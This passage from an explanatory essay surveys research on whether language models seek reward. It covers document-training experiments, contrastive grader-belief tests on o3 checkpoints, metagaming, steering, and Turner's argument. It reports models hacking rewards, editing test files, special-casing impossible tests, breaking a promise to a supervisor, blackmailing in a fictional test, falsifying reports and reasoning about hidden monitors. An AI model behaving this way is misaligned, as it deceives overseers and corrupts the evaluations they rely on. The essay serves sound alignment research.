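The model may instead have been imitating what it took to be normal behaviour for an AI, rather than aiming for a high score from a reward model. In one transcript, it described its habit of giving odds next to percentages as common among AI language models. Sheshadri and colleagues did find one internal feature that was active both when the model exploited several unrelated biases and when it read about them in the documents. That suggests a shared mechanism, but the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects,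 so it isn't clearly a representation of reward.

In the same transcript, recorded before the researchers trained it to hide its aim, the model attributed its habits to biases in the reward models used to train it. The models in the recipe experiment gave no such account of their training. This model's explanation came from the documents, including its mention of an Oxford University study of the biases, and was only partly right. The preference training had favoured these habits, but the scores came from a language model that checked answers against the list of biases, not from a biased model of human preferences.

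### Documents about reward hacking

Anthropic researchers also tested training on documents about how Claude itself responds to reward. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, defines reward hacking as getting a high reward while violating the intent of a request. The researchers wrote two sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without showing examples of it.

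In one set, Claude never hacks, Anthropic's training tasks are secure against hacking, and following the user's intent is the most efficient way to earn reward. In the other, Claude wants above all to maximise its reward and hacks whenever it can, the tasks are vulnerable, and hacking is the most efficient way to earn reward. Hu and colleagues trained several pretrained models on each set and gave them tasks that invited hacking, such as writing a phone review that created a positive impression. The table shows results for XL, the largest model in an internal series, and for a version of Claude Haiku.

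| Measure | No documents | "Never hacks" | "Always hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, XL | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, XL | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

The XL model reasoned about reward more often after either set, even though one set made it hack less. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the claim that following the user's intent earns the most reward. A model that believes this can think about its reward and still do what the user wants.

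The "always hacks" documents did not increase hacking in the second-largest model, and the researchers don't know why. Serious cheating remained very rare. In programming tasks with a visible flaw in the grading code, Haiku tried to overwrite the test function in 0.09% of cases after training on the "always hacks" documents and briefly on answer format, compared with 0.02% without the documents.

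Later training that was more realistic removed most of the worst effects. Attempts to overwrite the tests fell to zero or nearly zero, and the increase in deception disappeared under every training method but one, where deceptive reasoning stayed at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Smaller differences in hacking and flattery often remained, particularly after reinforcement learning. Training on supplied examples removed more of these differences, probably because reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, which already reflect the text it was trained on earlier.

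The documents' effect could return after fading. Hu and colleagues took models whose reasoning about reward had become very rare after supervised training, and trained them again in a toy environment where the grader accepted both honest and hacking solutions. All the models hacked more, but those trained on the "always hacks" documents also reasoned about reward far more often than the others, so the documents still affected which thoughts the new rewards reinforced.

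Hu and colleagues describe this work as preliminary, and they used a large amount of text on one subject, 92 million tokens in one set of documents and 150 million in the other. The documents also combined claims about what earns reward with claims about Claude's character. A model that came to see itself as a reward hacker might hack for that reason alone, whatever it believed about its grader. To isolate the effect of that belief, an experiment has to change only the claims about what the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues later did.

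### Adding and removing text about AI

A more natural test is to change what a model reads about AI during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One read ordinary web text, and another read the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more read ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios.

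| Pretraining text | Bad choices, topics covered by the added documents | Bad choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI thus made the models choose badly more often, an effect known as *self-fulfilling misalignment*. Adding good examples helped more than removing the discussion of AI. The benefit lasted through later training on conversations and preference pairs. After that training, when a system prompt told both models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time and the model with ordinary text 34%. The model with bad examples also ended up better than the one with ordinary text, which is hard to explain if models simply become what they read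 about.

Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where beliefs about a grader would matter most. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* added this step. In March 2026, its researchers trained copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on Tice and colleagues' good or bad examples, then put them through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning. The copies still differed as expected on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but by less. On more realistic conversations, the two sets of examples mostly gave similar results. On agent tasks, including programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating, neither set made a significant difference on average.

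Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on a large set of them reduced a model's rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%, and the improvements from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. For instance, OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so its later training was unlikely to reward the good behaviour in the documents.

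These three studies are about how AIs behave in general, and none isolates what a model believes about its reward. But they make it likely that ordinary pretraining text, and not just a concentrated set of invented documents, affects what a model expects an AI to do. Whether such an expectation lasts through reinforcement learning seems to depend on what that training rewards.

Developers can also use text to settle questions that examples leave open. Anthropic has proposed training models on documents about their behavioural specification before fine-tuning, because demonstrations often fit several principles equally well. A reward can likewise fit two rules, as in the coin game, and developers could use a document to teach the model which rule they meant.

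### What text leaves out

A model can learn from text that graders exist, what they usually check and how they tend to fail, but it can't learn the score of the answer it is writing, and general descriptions don't show whether its own grader is typical. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, often wrongly favours answers with redundant spacing. A model might guess from the literature that its grader favours long or flattering answers, but it would have little reason to guess that it favours redundant spacing. Later models can learn of this bias from the paper, and might wrongly expect it in other graders.

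Models have some ability to tell which texts are reliable. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented news sources, together with facts that agreed with one source more often than the other. When the more reliable source was right in three quarters of cases, the model's answers matched it 92% of the time for chatbots the model had seen only in the descriptions. But this required evidence in the training text of which source had been right, and a policy-gradient run doesn't provide its rewards as training text.

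Seeing the reward would correct many false beliefs quickly. Suppose a model is 90% sure that its grader runs only three known tests, and it writes a program that handles just those three inputs. If the belief is true, the program has a 5% chance of scoring zero because of some other fault, compared with a 95% chance if the belief is false. If the model saw a score of zero and updated by Bayes' rule, its confidence would fall to 32%, and a second zero would lower it to about 2%.

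GRPO might not correct the same mistake. If the belief leads the model to special-case the three inputs in all sixteen attempts, every attempt scores zero, so the scores don't change the weights. If one attempt solves the general problem, the update makes general solutions more likely but may not change what the model believes about the tests. It also makes the reasoning in the failed attempts less likely, so the model might just stop mentioning the belief.

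Højmark and colleagues note that further training usually reduces a model's mistakes about its grader. This is most plausible for mistakes that lower the reward in some attempts but not in others. If detailed comments don't affect the score, a model that wrongly believes its grader rewards them may keep writing them indefinitely, because the rewards don't consistently favor changing either the habit or the belief.

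## Whether models act on what they believe is rewarded

A model can hold a belief about its grader, true or false, without acting on it. Højmark and colleagues set out to measure how far such beliefs guide behaviour. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Their term "grader" also includes test scorers and monitors that watch the model in ordinary use. The definition applies whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

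This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers change a model's belief about what is rewarded and see whether its behaviour changes. Reading the model's reasoning is a weaker test, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it, or discuss the grader at length and then do something unrelated.

### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose a model learns from documents that its grader prefers Python list comprehensions, which build a list in one line, to for-loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, since developers usually try to build graders that reward what users want. Højmark and colleagues call this inference *belief transfer*. Reading thousands of documents about comprehensions could also make the model think of them more often.

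Belief transfer spoiled the first experiments. The researchers had trained several models to please a known authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, and then gave them documents about the preferences of one authority at a time. The models' coding style shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional European regulation that required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions.

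### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues solved this by putting the grader in conflict with someone else. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and a second copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round. Neither copy can please both. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

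Here $f$ is a feature of the code, such as comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is its opposite. $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other authority. $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ is how often the feature appears in code from the copy that believes the grader prefers $f$ and the other authority prefers $\neg f$. If 90% of that copy's answers use comprehensions and 20% of the other copy's do, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the model followed the other authority's preference more often. Both copies read about both styles, so an effect that changes the frequency of comprehensions by the same amount in both cancels out.

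Percentage points can hide an effect when a feature is almost always present or almost always absent, because its rate has little room to move. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore use the difference in log-odds,

$$\Delta_f=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rates in the first formula, with a small adjustment that keeps the result finite when a rate is 0% or 100%.

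They chose three features of code that have no correct answer: whether it uses comprehensions or for-loops, whether it uses single or double quotation marks, and whether it catches errors or stops when one occurs. They compared the grader's preferences with competing ones from users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which was a control because it has little to do with a model's situation. About 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, described each authority's preference on each feature. In one invented screencast script, for example, solutions with comprehensions pass 96% of the grader's quality checks.

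The documents describe only what each authority prefers and never show a model acting on those preferences, so the model has no example to imitate. Højmark and colleagues also left out the markers and web pages that Slocum and colleagues had added to their training data. In early trials that included this material, models could recite the preferences but often didn't apply them when writing code.

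### Models with a known aim

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues needed models whose aims they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they gave the original model office and programming tasks with conflicting requests and told it whom to serve. They kept the attempts in which it obeyed, rewrote its reasoning to present pleasing that party as its own goal, and trained the new version on the results.

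On short Python problems, every version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. For example, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions. But on three other coding tests, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original model already favoured the grader, and that this version had learned its aim least well. Its gaps had still moved towards users compared with the original model.

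A single gap can therefore point the wrong way. It can also be biased if one authority's documents are more convincing than another's. The main results compare two models trained on the same documents, which avoids most of this problem.

### Four checkpoints of one training run

The first comparison used four checkpoints from the capability-focused part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of two authorities, a feature and a direction, and ran them on 14 coding tests. Ten involved an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a safety report, but the comparison considered only the style of the code.

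On average, the grader's lead over each of its three rivals grew between the early and late checkpoints. Allowing for chance variation in the sampled answers, the estimated probability of an increase was 1.000 for each rival. Gaps between two authorities other than the grader changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anyone's preferences.

The increase was clear on the short Python problems, but on a set of coding tasks with a moral dilemma, the probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown was only 17%. On programming exercises where the model worked with tools, the three probabilities ranged from 60% to 81%, which is weak evidence of any change. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the results differed. These tasks may draw out less reward-seeking, or the model may think of the documents less often while doing them.

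### Keeping a promise

Quotation marks are morally neutral, so Højmark and colleagues wrote another set of documents in which one authority wants tasks completed at any cost and the other wants honesty. They then gave the model a programming task that it could complete only with a certain editing tool. To get access, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint made the promise and then broke it.

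| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70.

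Both sets of documents brought the early checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking well below its level before document training. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. The late checkpoint broke far fewer promises than before when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. It stayed close to its original rate when it believed that the grader rewards completion, possibly because it already expected this of graders. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a belief about the grader made the model more dishonest than it had been.

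In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and considers admitting that it can't do the task. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests (small programs that check the code), that these would fail, and that its answers usually pass when the tests pass. It makes the promise and breaks it. The researchers picked this transcript as a clear example, so it isn't evidence of how often the model reasons this way. In another test, where the model faced penalties unless it falsified a regulatory report, the two beliefs again produced a small difference in the early checkpoint and a large one in the late checkpoint.

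### Models trained to cheat

For a further comparison, Højmark and colleagues used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. Redwood had rewarded versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for passing unit tests and did not check how they passed them. Both learned to edit the test files.

The table shows the gap on comprehensions in short Python problems, averaged over the grader's three rivals.

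| Model | Before training to cheat | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, and a habit of editing tests wouldn't by itself make a model choose comprehensions over loops. Training on one kind of cheating seems to have made the models more responsive to whatever they believed a grader wanted. Redwood's staff had independently noticed that the gpt-oss model learned faster in training and reasoned more openly about reward, which is consistent with its larger increase.

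Document training could have removed the cheating and left Højmark and colleagues measuring a different kind of model. To check, they gave both models problems with a test that no honest program could pass. The gpt-oss cheater now edited test files only 2% of the time, no more than the ordinary version. But it got the impossible test to pass in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the ordinary version, mostly by writing special cases into its program. In one check, the researchers asked it in a plain conversation which style an authority preferred. In about a quarter of its answers, it gave no preference and instead tried to search a code repository, the web or some other source that wasn't there.

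### What else could have widened the gap

The late o3 checkpoint may have had larger gaps because it remembered the documents better. When the researchers asked directly, all four checkpoints could almost always name the grader's preference, but the later ones brought it up more often during tasks. Among the 20% of answers with the longest reasoning on the ten tests with ethical conflicts, the early checkpoint mentioned a preference from the documents about 1% of the time and the late one about 11%.

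Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model correctly recalled a preference. The grader's average advantage very probably still grew. But the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tests, so this check depends on very little data.

On the four original coding tests, when the o3 checkpoints recalled a preference while working, it was nearly always the grader's. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the grader prefers single quotation marks and uses them, without mentioning that leadership prefers double ones. Part of the increase may therefore come from the model thinking of the grader more often, and not from knowingly choosing the grader over the developer. Beliefs about reward would still be guiding behaviour more in that case. The promise-breaking transcript is better evidence of a knowing choice,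 because the model recalls both sides.

Poor recall can also hide reward-seeking. The leadership-pleasing version of gpt-oss could name European law's preference only 27% of the time after training on conflicting documents about the law and leadership, but every time after training on the documents about the law alone. In 18% of its answers, the model recalled both preferences correctly and still gave leadership's. On the promise task, Kimi K2.5 mentioned the documents about error handling in only about 1% of its answers. A small gap there could mean that the model doesn't care about the grader, or merely that it didn't recall the documents. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training method many times before the results became reliable, so a small gap in a new model would be hard to interpret.

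Some other explanations look less likely. The increase also appeared when the researchers compared answers with reasoning of similar length, and when they used percentage points instead of log-odds. The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the difference was similar for all four authorities. A model that has become a better programmer may find a code grader more relevant than a user or an executive whenever it writes code, and this explanation remains partly open. Højmark and colleagues suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is just as relevant to code, but haven't yet done so.

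Each result also comes from a single round of document training. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model, the rates stayed within six points of each other, although any two of the five document sets shared more than 80% of their contents.

All the measurements apply to particular tasks, most of them short. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of input, since a model could think about graders when writing code and about users in conversation. The o3 results come from one training run and don't describe the version OpenAI released, which had further training.

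### Reasoning about graders during training

Models' written reasoning provides a different kind of evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured how often, during the same training run, o3 reasoned about feedback or oversight outside the story of a task, which they call metagaming. It became more common in both alignment tests and difficult engineering tests. On the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment training. That share stayed at zero on the engineering tests, so the model wasn't just making the same remark everywhere.

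In the test with the regulatory report, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. According to a note in OpenAI's version of the article, the model did not get significantly better at telling real tasks from tests when asked about them afterwards. Training may therefore have changed how often the model thought about oversight more than how well it could recognise oversight.

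In one test, the prompt warned the model that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its release, and the model reasoned increasingly about being in an evaluation during training. This reasoning did not increase when the prompt instead warned that scoring *below* the threshold would prevent release.

Critics have objected to this reading of the transcripts because the definition of metagaming relies on a boundary between what is inside a task's story and what is outside it, which depends on what the task's writer had in mind. Someone who sets a programming problem may well want the model to think about how to judge a solution, because that is part of solving it. The model has only the text, and it can't work out what the writer meant without thinking about the writer. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint has to decide whether a benchmark question is "part of a process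 by which developers oversee your behavior". The wording is ambiguous, and the model can hardly decide without considering who wrote the question and why, so long reasoning about the question's origin is a sensible response.

This objection is convincing against treating metagaming as a fault. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't treat it as one, and state that it does no harm in itself. The objection explains the increase during training less well, because the tasks stayed the same while the model changed. In some transcripts, the model's reasoning also includes concerns about hidden tests or monitors that the task never mentioned, which are harder to explain as an attempt to understand the instructions.

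But metagaming doesn't establish that a model is seeking reward, because a model can think about a grader and then ignore it or act against the grader's preferences. In one test, the model filled in a survey about its wish for power and then had to give a safety board a copy. It reasoned about oversight more as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. Højmark and colleagues therefore measured behaviour under opposite beliefs instead of counting remarks about graders.

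Later safety training had mixed effects. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% of attempts at the late checkpoint to 58.3% in the released o3. On the regulatory report, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

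### Grader awareness inside the network

If a model can think about its grader without writing it down, researchers have to look for signs of such thinking in the network's internal activity. Anthropic has done this for two of its models, and Højmark and colleagues summarise the results from the system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models.

Anthropic used a monitor to read the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Højmark and colleagues report that the monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the sampled reinforcement learning episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Early snapshots of the model also speculated openly about what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers to it.

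Anthropic studied Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a network's activity. The probes showed that the model represented tasks differently depending on whether they were easy or hard to exploit for reward. This difference grew during training, and so did reasoning about graders that the model did not write out.

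Anthropic also intervened on this activity by *steering*, which means adding or subtracting a pattern of activity while the network runs. Steering against Fable 5's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training tasks, so the representation was probably helping it earn reward. The probes could not show this, because a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

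However, disturbing a network can make it worse at a task for reasons unrelated to graders. The drop in reward after steering would be most convincing if equally strong disturbances to unrelated activity lowered the reward less. Steering can also have confusing effects. In the notes on OpenAI's blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe steering o3 and its late checkpoint towards or away from a representation of being in an evaluation. In some tests, steering in either direction removed misaligned actions, which they take as a sign that "evaluation or deployment" was the wrong concept for describing what that model was tracking.

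In their shorter account, Højmark and colleagues classify the Anthropic results as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. A model could represent its grader to understand what a task requires and still follow the user's wishes whenever they conflict with the grader's. Anthropic's experiments did not set the grader against a rival, as the contrastive documents do. Their advantage over the document experiments is that they examine the model during its actual training tasks, without first giving it false beliefs.

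### A belief that the reward did not supply

The document experiments separate what a model believes about reward from how much it relies on those beliefs, which ordinary training mixes together. Both copies of the late o3 checkpoint started from the same weights and so had the same reward history, but one broke its promise 87% of the time and the other 9%. The difference must come from the documents, since no reward in the run had depended on their claims about the grader. The early and late checkpoints were given the same documents, but the late one had undergone further reinforcement learning. If the alternative explanations are wrong, that training increased how much the model relied on beliefs about reward, while the content of the beliefs came from text.

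A policy gradient can train a model to act on its beliefs about what is rewarded without giving it any description of the grader. Suppose that in half of its attempts at a programming task, a model considers what the tests are likely to check and writes its code accordingly. These attempts pass 60% of the time, and the others 50%. In a large group, GRPO then gives the first kind an average advantage of about +0.10 and the second kind about −0.10. Test suites differ between tasks, so over many tasks the updates would favour what the more successful attempts share, which is the habit of working out what the grader rewards and then doing it. Once training has strengthened this habit, the model can apply it to a claim it has recently read about what a grader rewards, even if the claim is false.

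This account is consistent with how little information a reward carries, but it remains a hypothesis about the o3 run because Højmark and colleagues measured the result of the training, not which episodes produced it. Their earliest checkpoint had already undergone some reinforcement learning, so the experiments also don't show how much of the habit the model had picked up from text before its first reward.

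## What this means for the claim that reward is not the optimization target

Højmark and colleagues found that whether a late o3 checkpoint kept its promise depended largely on what it believed its grader rewarded. This appears to contradict Turner's 2022 claim, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that aim at reward. Whether it does depends on what he meant by aiming at reward, and on how much of his argument relies on the policy never observing its reward.

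### Turner's definition

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one. In his example, the agent can either eat pizza without getting the reward for it or get the reward without eating any. A model that writes programs would face the same choice if it could either submit a working program that scores zero or write no program and set its own score to the maximum.

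The definition of a reward optimizer covers only choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward anywhere in its network. An agent that had learned by rote to press a reward button would qualify even if it had no beliefs about reward. By contrast, reward-seeking, as Højmark and colleagues define it, requires a model to represent its grader and act on beliefs about it, but not to give up the task. A model that writes list comprehensions because it thinks the grader likes them is seeking reward, yet its program still works, so it has not faced Turner's choice between the task and reward.

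In his essay, Turner predicts that trained agents will not come to value reward for its own sake above everything else. He also argues that a reward function describes a series of changes to a network, not how good each outcome is. A note he added in 2023 limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment to plan, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

### The robot and the button

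In Turner's main example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, and each press triggers a weight update.

Turner's argument starts from the observation that an update makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. He originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but withdrew that wording a few months later because it isn't true of policy gradients in general. The effect of an update also depends on what the network already computes, since it is easier to build on existing concepts than to create new ones. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and then gets a fright from a bear can easily come to run from all large furry animals.

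Early in training, the robot's network computes things about trash, cans and arm movements. Turner sees no reason why it would compute that putting trash away leads to reward, just as nobody would expect it to compute that putting trash away leads to blue walls if the room had blue walls. So the updates build motives about trash. Motives about reward might form later, but Turner expects them to be weaker.

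Eventually the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button, and it decides whether to press it based on the motives it has by then. It leaves the button alone because pressing the button would make the robot more inclined to press buttons, and it would then put away less trash.

Mathematical results that guarantee an optimal policy seem to contradict this. One such method, value iteration, keeps a table of how much reward the agent can expect from each state, and repeatedly updates each entry from the states one move away:

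$$V(s)=\max_a\big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\,\big].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. With $\gamma=0.9$, a state from which one move earns 100 has a value of 100, the state before it 90, and the one before that 81. Twenty moves before the state worth 100, the value is still about 12, so the agent would pass up a nearby reward of 10 to pursue it. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would cross the world to take cocaine if it were rewarding enough.

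People don't learn this way, and neither do policies. Value iteration needs to know where every action leads, and the guarantees for methods that learn from experience require the agent to keep trying every action. A policy gradient learns only from what the policy actually does. In the simplest case, with a separate internal score for each action, the average push on the score of action $b$ is proportional to

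$$\pi_b\,(r_b-\bar r),$$

where $\pi_b$ is the probability of the action, $r_b$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. Suppose that tampering with the grader would earn 100, honest work earns 1, and the policy tampers once in a billion attempts. The average push towards tampering is then about $10^{-7}$. A run of 5.3 million answers, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, has only about a 0.5% chance of containing a single case.

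If the robot bumped into the button early on, the update would make it more likely to press the button again. Turner would keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effect of pressing it.

In the discussion below the essay, he gave another example. An agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for reaching raspberries could get 100 for reaching a blueberry at the end of a maze. If it foresees that getting the blueberry would make it care about blueberries, it can avoid the maze and keep its present motives. A critic replied that an agent able to predict this change in itself could also predict the larger reward, and would go for it. They disagree about whether the agent ranks its plans by predicted reward, which would lead it to the blueberry, or by what earlier training taught it to value, which might not. The critic had in mind systems built to plan with predicted rewards,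 which the 2023 note excludes.

### Ringer's version

Ringer wrote *Models Don't "Get Reward"* to restate part of Turner's argument more clearly, and he relies much more directly on the policy never observing its reward. He asks the reader to imagine a conscious model that wakes up in some environment with no memories, takes some actions, loses consciousness and wakes up again, slightly altered. It never receives anything. Reward determines which parameters survive, as in his example of dogs that are bred for sitting but never fed a biscuit. He concludes that whatever goal the model learns, it won't be to get more reward, because the model doesn't see the reward.

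Ringer uses this to correct a common story about deception, in which people reward a model for answers they approve of, and the model deceives them to get more reward. He replaces it with two possibilities. People may approve of deceptive answers by mistake, so training makes such answers more common without the model aiming at anything. Or training may favour a model that pursues an internal goal closely correlated with the evaluators' scores, and this goal may give the model a reason to deceive them. Ringer had been certain that a capable model would work out what its trainers reward and play along. After making this distinction, he thought it could happen, but only if training first gave the model goals.

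His conclusion is weaker because a model could learn a goal that correlates closely with reward. Suppose a reward function counts the letter "e" in each answer, and training produces a model that tries to write as many e's as it can. A reader argued that such a model maximises its reward, but Ringer answered that it maximises e's. If someone changed the code to count t's, the model would keep writing e's, whereas a model that aimed at reward would switch to t's once it learned of the change. As long as the code counts e's, the scores don't distinguish the two models.

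### Where non-observation matters

Turner and Ringer use several steps to reach their conclusion, and only some of them depend on the reward's absence from the policy's input.

| Step | Does it depend on the policy not observing its reward? |
|---|---|
| Reward affects the policy only by changing its weights | Yes. A network with the reward as an input can also respond to it directly |
| Early in training, the policy computes nothing about reward | Partly. The missing input removes one source of such computation, but text is another |
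| Motives about the task form first | Only because of the step above |
| A capable agent protects the motives it has | No |
| The learned goal cannot be reward (Ringer) | Yes, if a policy can aim only at what it observes |

The assumption in the last row is false. People work for a reputation after their death, which they will never observe. The late o3 checkpoint had never read a reward either, but it decoded a hint about one and changed its answer to match. Language models have other sources of information about reward. For a policy without such sources, Ringer's conclusion is probable, and it is close to certain if the policy has no concept of reward at all.

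Turner relies less on the policy never observing its reward. He applied the same argument to people, whose brains do receive something like a reward signal. But he did use non-observation to defend his claim about early training. To get through a maze, a network has to tell exits from walls, so training builds features for both. The network doesn't need to represent where the reward is stored in a computer's memory, because the choice between left and right doesn't depend on it.

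A policy wouldn't necessarily aim at reward even if it received reward as an input. As the bandit example showed, a network can ignore its reward record if the same arm always gives the reward. The lack of this input therefore rules out one way a policy could come to aim at reward, and further arguments are needed to address the others.

### Does selection favour thinking about reward?

An early critic of Turner's essay argued that it underestimates selection. Once a policy understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to score better than trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore come to favour policies that think about reward.

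Turner replied that training selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. He expected the agent to settle on one of these correlates before it ever aimed at reward.

That reply works only as long as the correlates of reward occur together, and with real graders they sometimes don't. Suppose a model trains with GRPO on 1,000 programming tasks, making sixteen attempts at each, and 20 of the tasks have faulty tests that reject correct programs but accept some other program. On every task, eight attempts just try to solve the problem, and the other eight consider what the tests will accept and always pass. Assume every attempt passes on the 980 sound tasks. The sixteen scores for each of those tasks are then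 equal, so the weights don't change. On each faulty task, the eight attempts that considered the tests have an advantage of +1 and the other eight have −1. The faulty tasks are only 2% of the total, but they produce all of the learning, and all of it favours considering the tests. On these tasks, unlike in the maze, choosing well depends on information about the grader.

This shows that selection can favour an aim other than the task, but not how close that aim is to reward itself.

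| Possible aim | In a programming task | When training favours it over the aim in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | The program works | – |
| Satisfy the grader | The program passes the tests | When the tests are wrong or incomplete |
| Raise the reward | The recorded score is high | When some attempts raise the score without passing the tests |

Wrong or incomplete tests are common, but a policy raises its score without passing the tests only if it can reach the software that records the score and happens to try. Selection is therefore a good reason to expect policies that try to satisfy graders, but a much weaker reason to expect reward optimizers in Turner's sense.

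Even on the faulty tasks, the model need not learn anything as general as satisfying graders, because a narrow habit of following the visible tests whenever they conflict with the instructions might earn the same scores. Varied training makes the general habit more likely, as Turner recognised in his essay. If an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, thinking about reward can help with both, but only the mazes reinforce skill at mazes. He added that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do what earns reward. His point about breadth is similar to the previous section's account of how o3's training could have strengthened a habit of working out what graders want.

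The critic also asked how gradient descent could produce new kinds of thought if it mostly builds on existing ones. GPT-3, for example, started as random numbers and came to represent the meanings of words. Turner replied that training on text gives an exact gradient towards the right next word, while reinforcement learning only reweights what the agent has already tried. This difference is real, but it no longer helps his argument when applied to language models, because they learn the concept of reward from text before any reinforcement learning begins. A policy gradient then only has to strengthen the use of that concept.

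The claim that a capable agent protects its motives raises another difficulty. A model that cares about something other than reward has a reason to score well if it understands that training will change it when it scores badly. Højmark and colleagues call this *instrumental* reward-seeking, as opposed to *terminal* reward-seeking, in which the model treats approval as an end in itself. The same foresight that keeps Turner's robot away from the button could make a language model pay close attention to its grader. Such a model wouldn't refute Turner's claim about what agents value for its own sake, but during training it might behave just like a model that did value reward.

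### Policies that learn to optimize reward

Gwern objects that a training algorithm and the policy it produces can work in completely different ways. REINFORCE doesn't plan or represent an environment, but it can train a recurrent network that keeps track of which bandit arm gives reward and switches when the rewards change. So even if an algorithm doesn't optimize reward, a policy it trains might. Gwern therefore considers Turner's claim wrong even within the limits of the 2023 note.

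This refutes any claim that a policy gradient can never produce such a policy. But Turner accepts in his essay that reward can become an agent's target, and denies only that it usually will. The bandit also can't settle whether the network is a reward optimizer by his definition. It contains no task apart from getting reward, so nobody can test whether the network would choose reward over a separate task.

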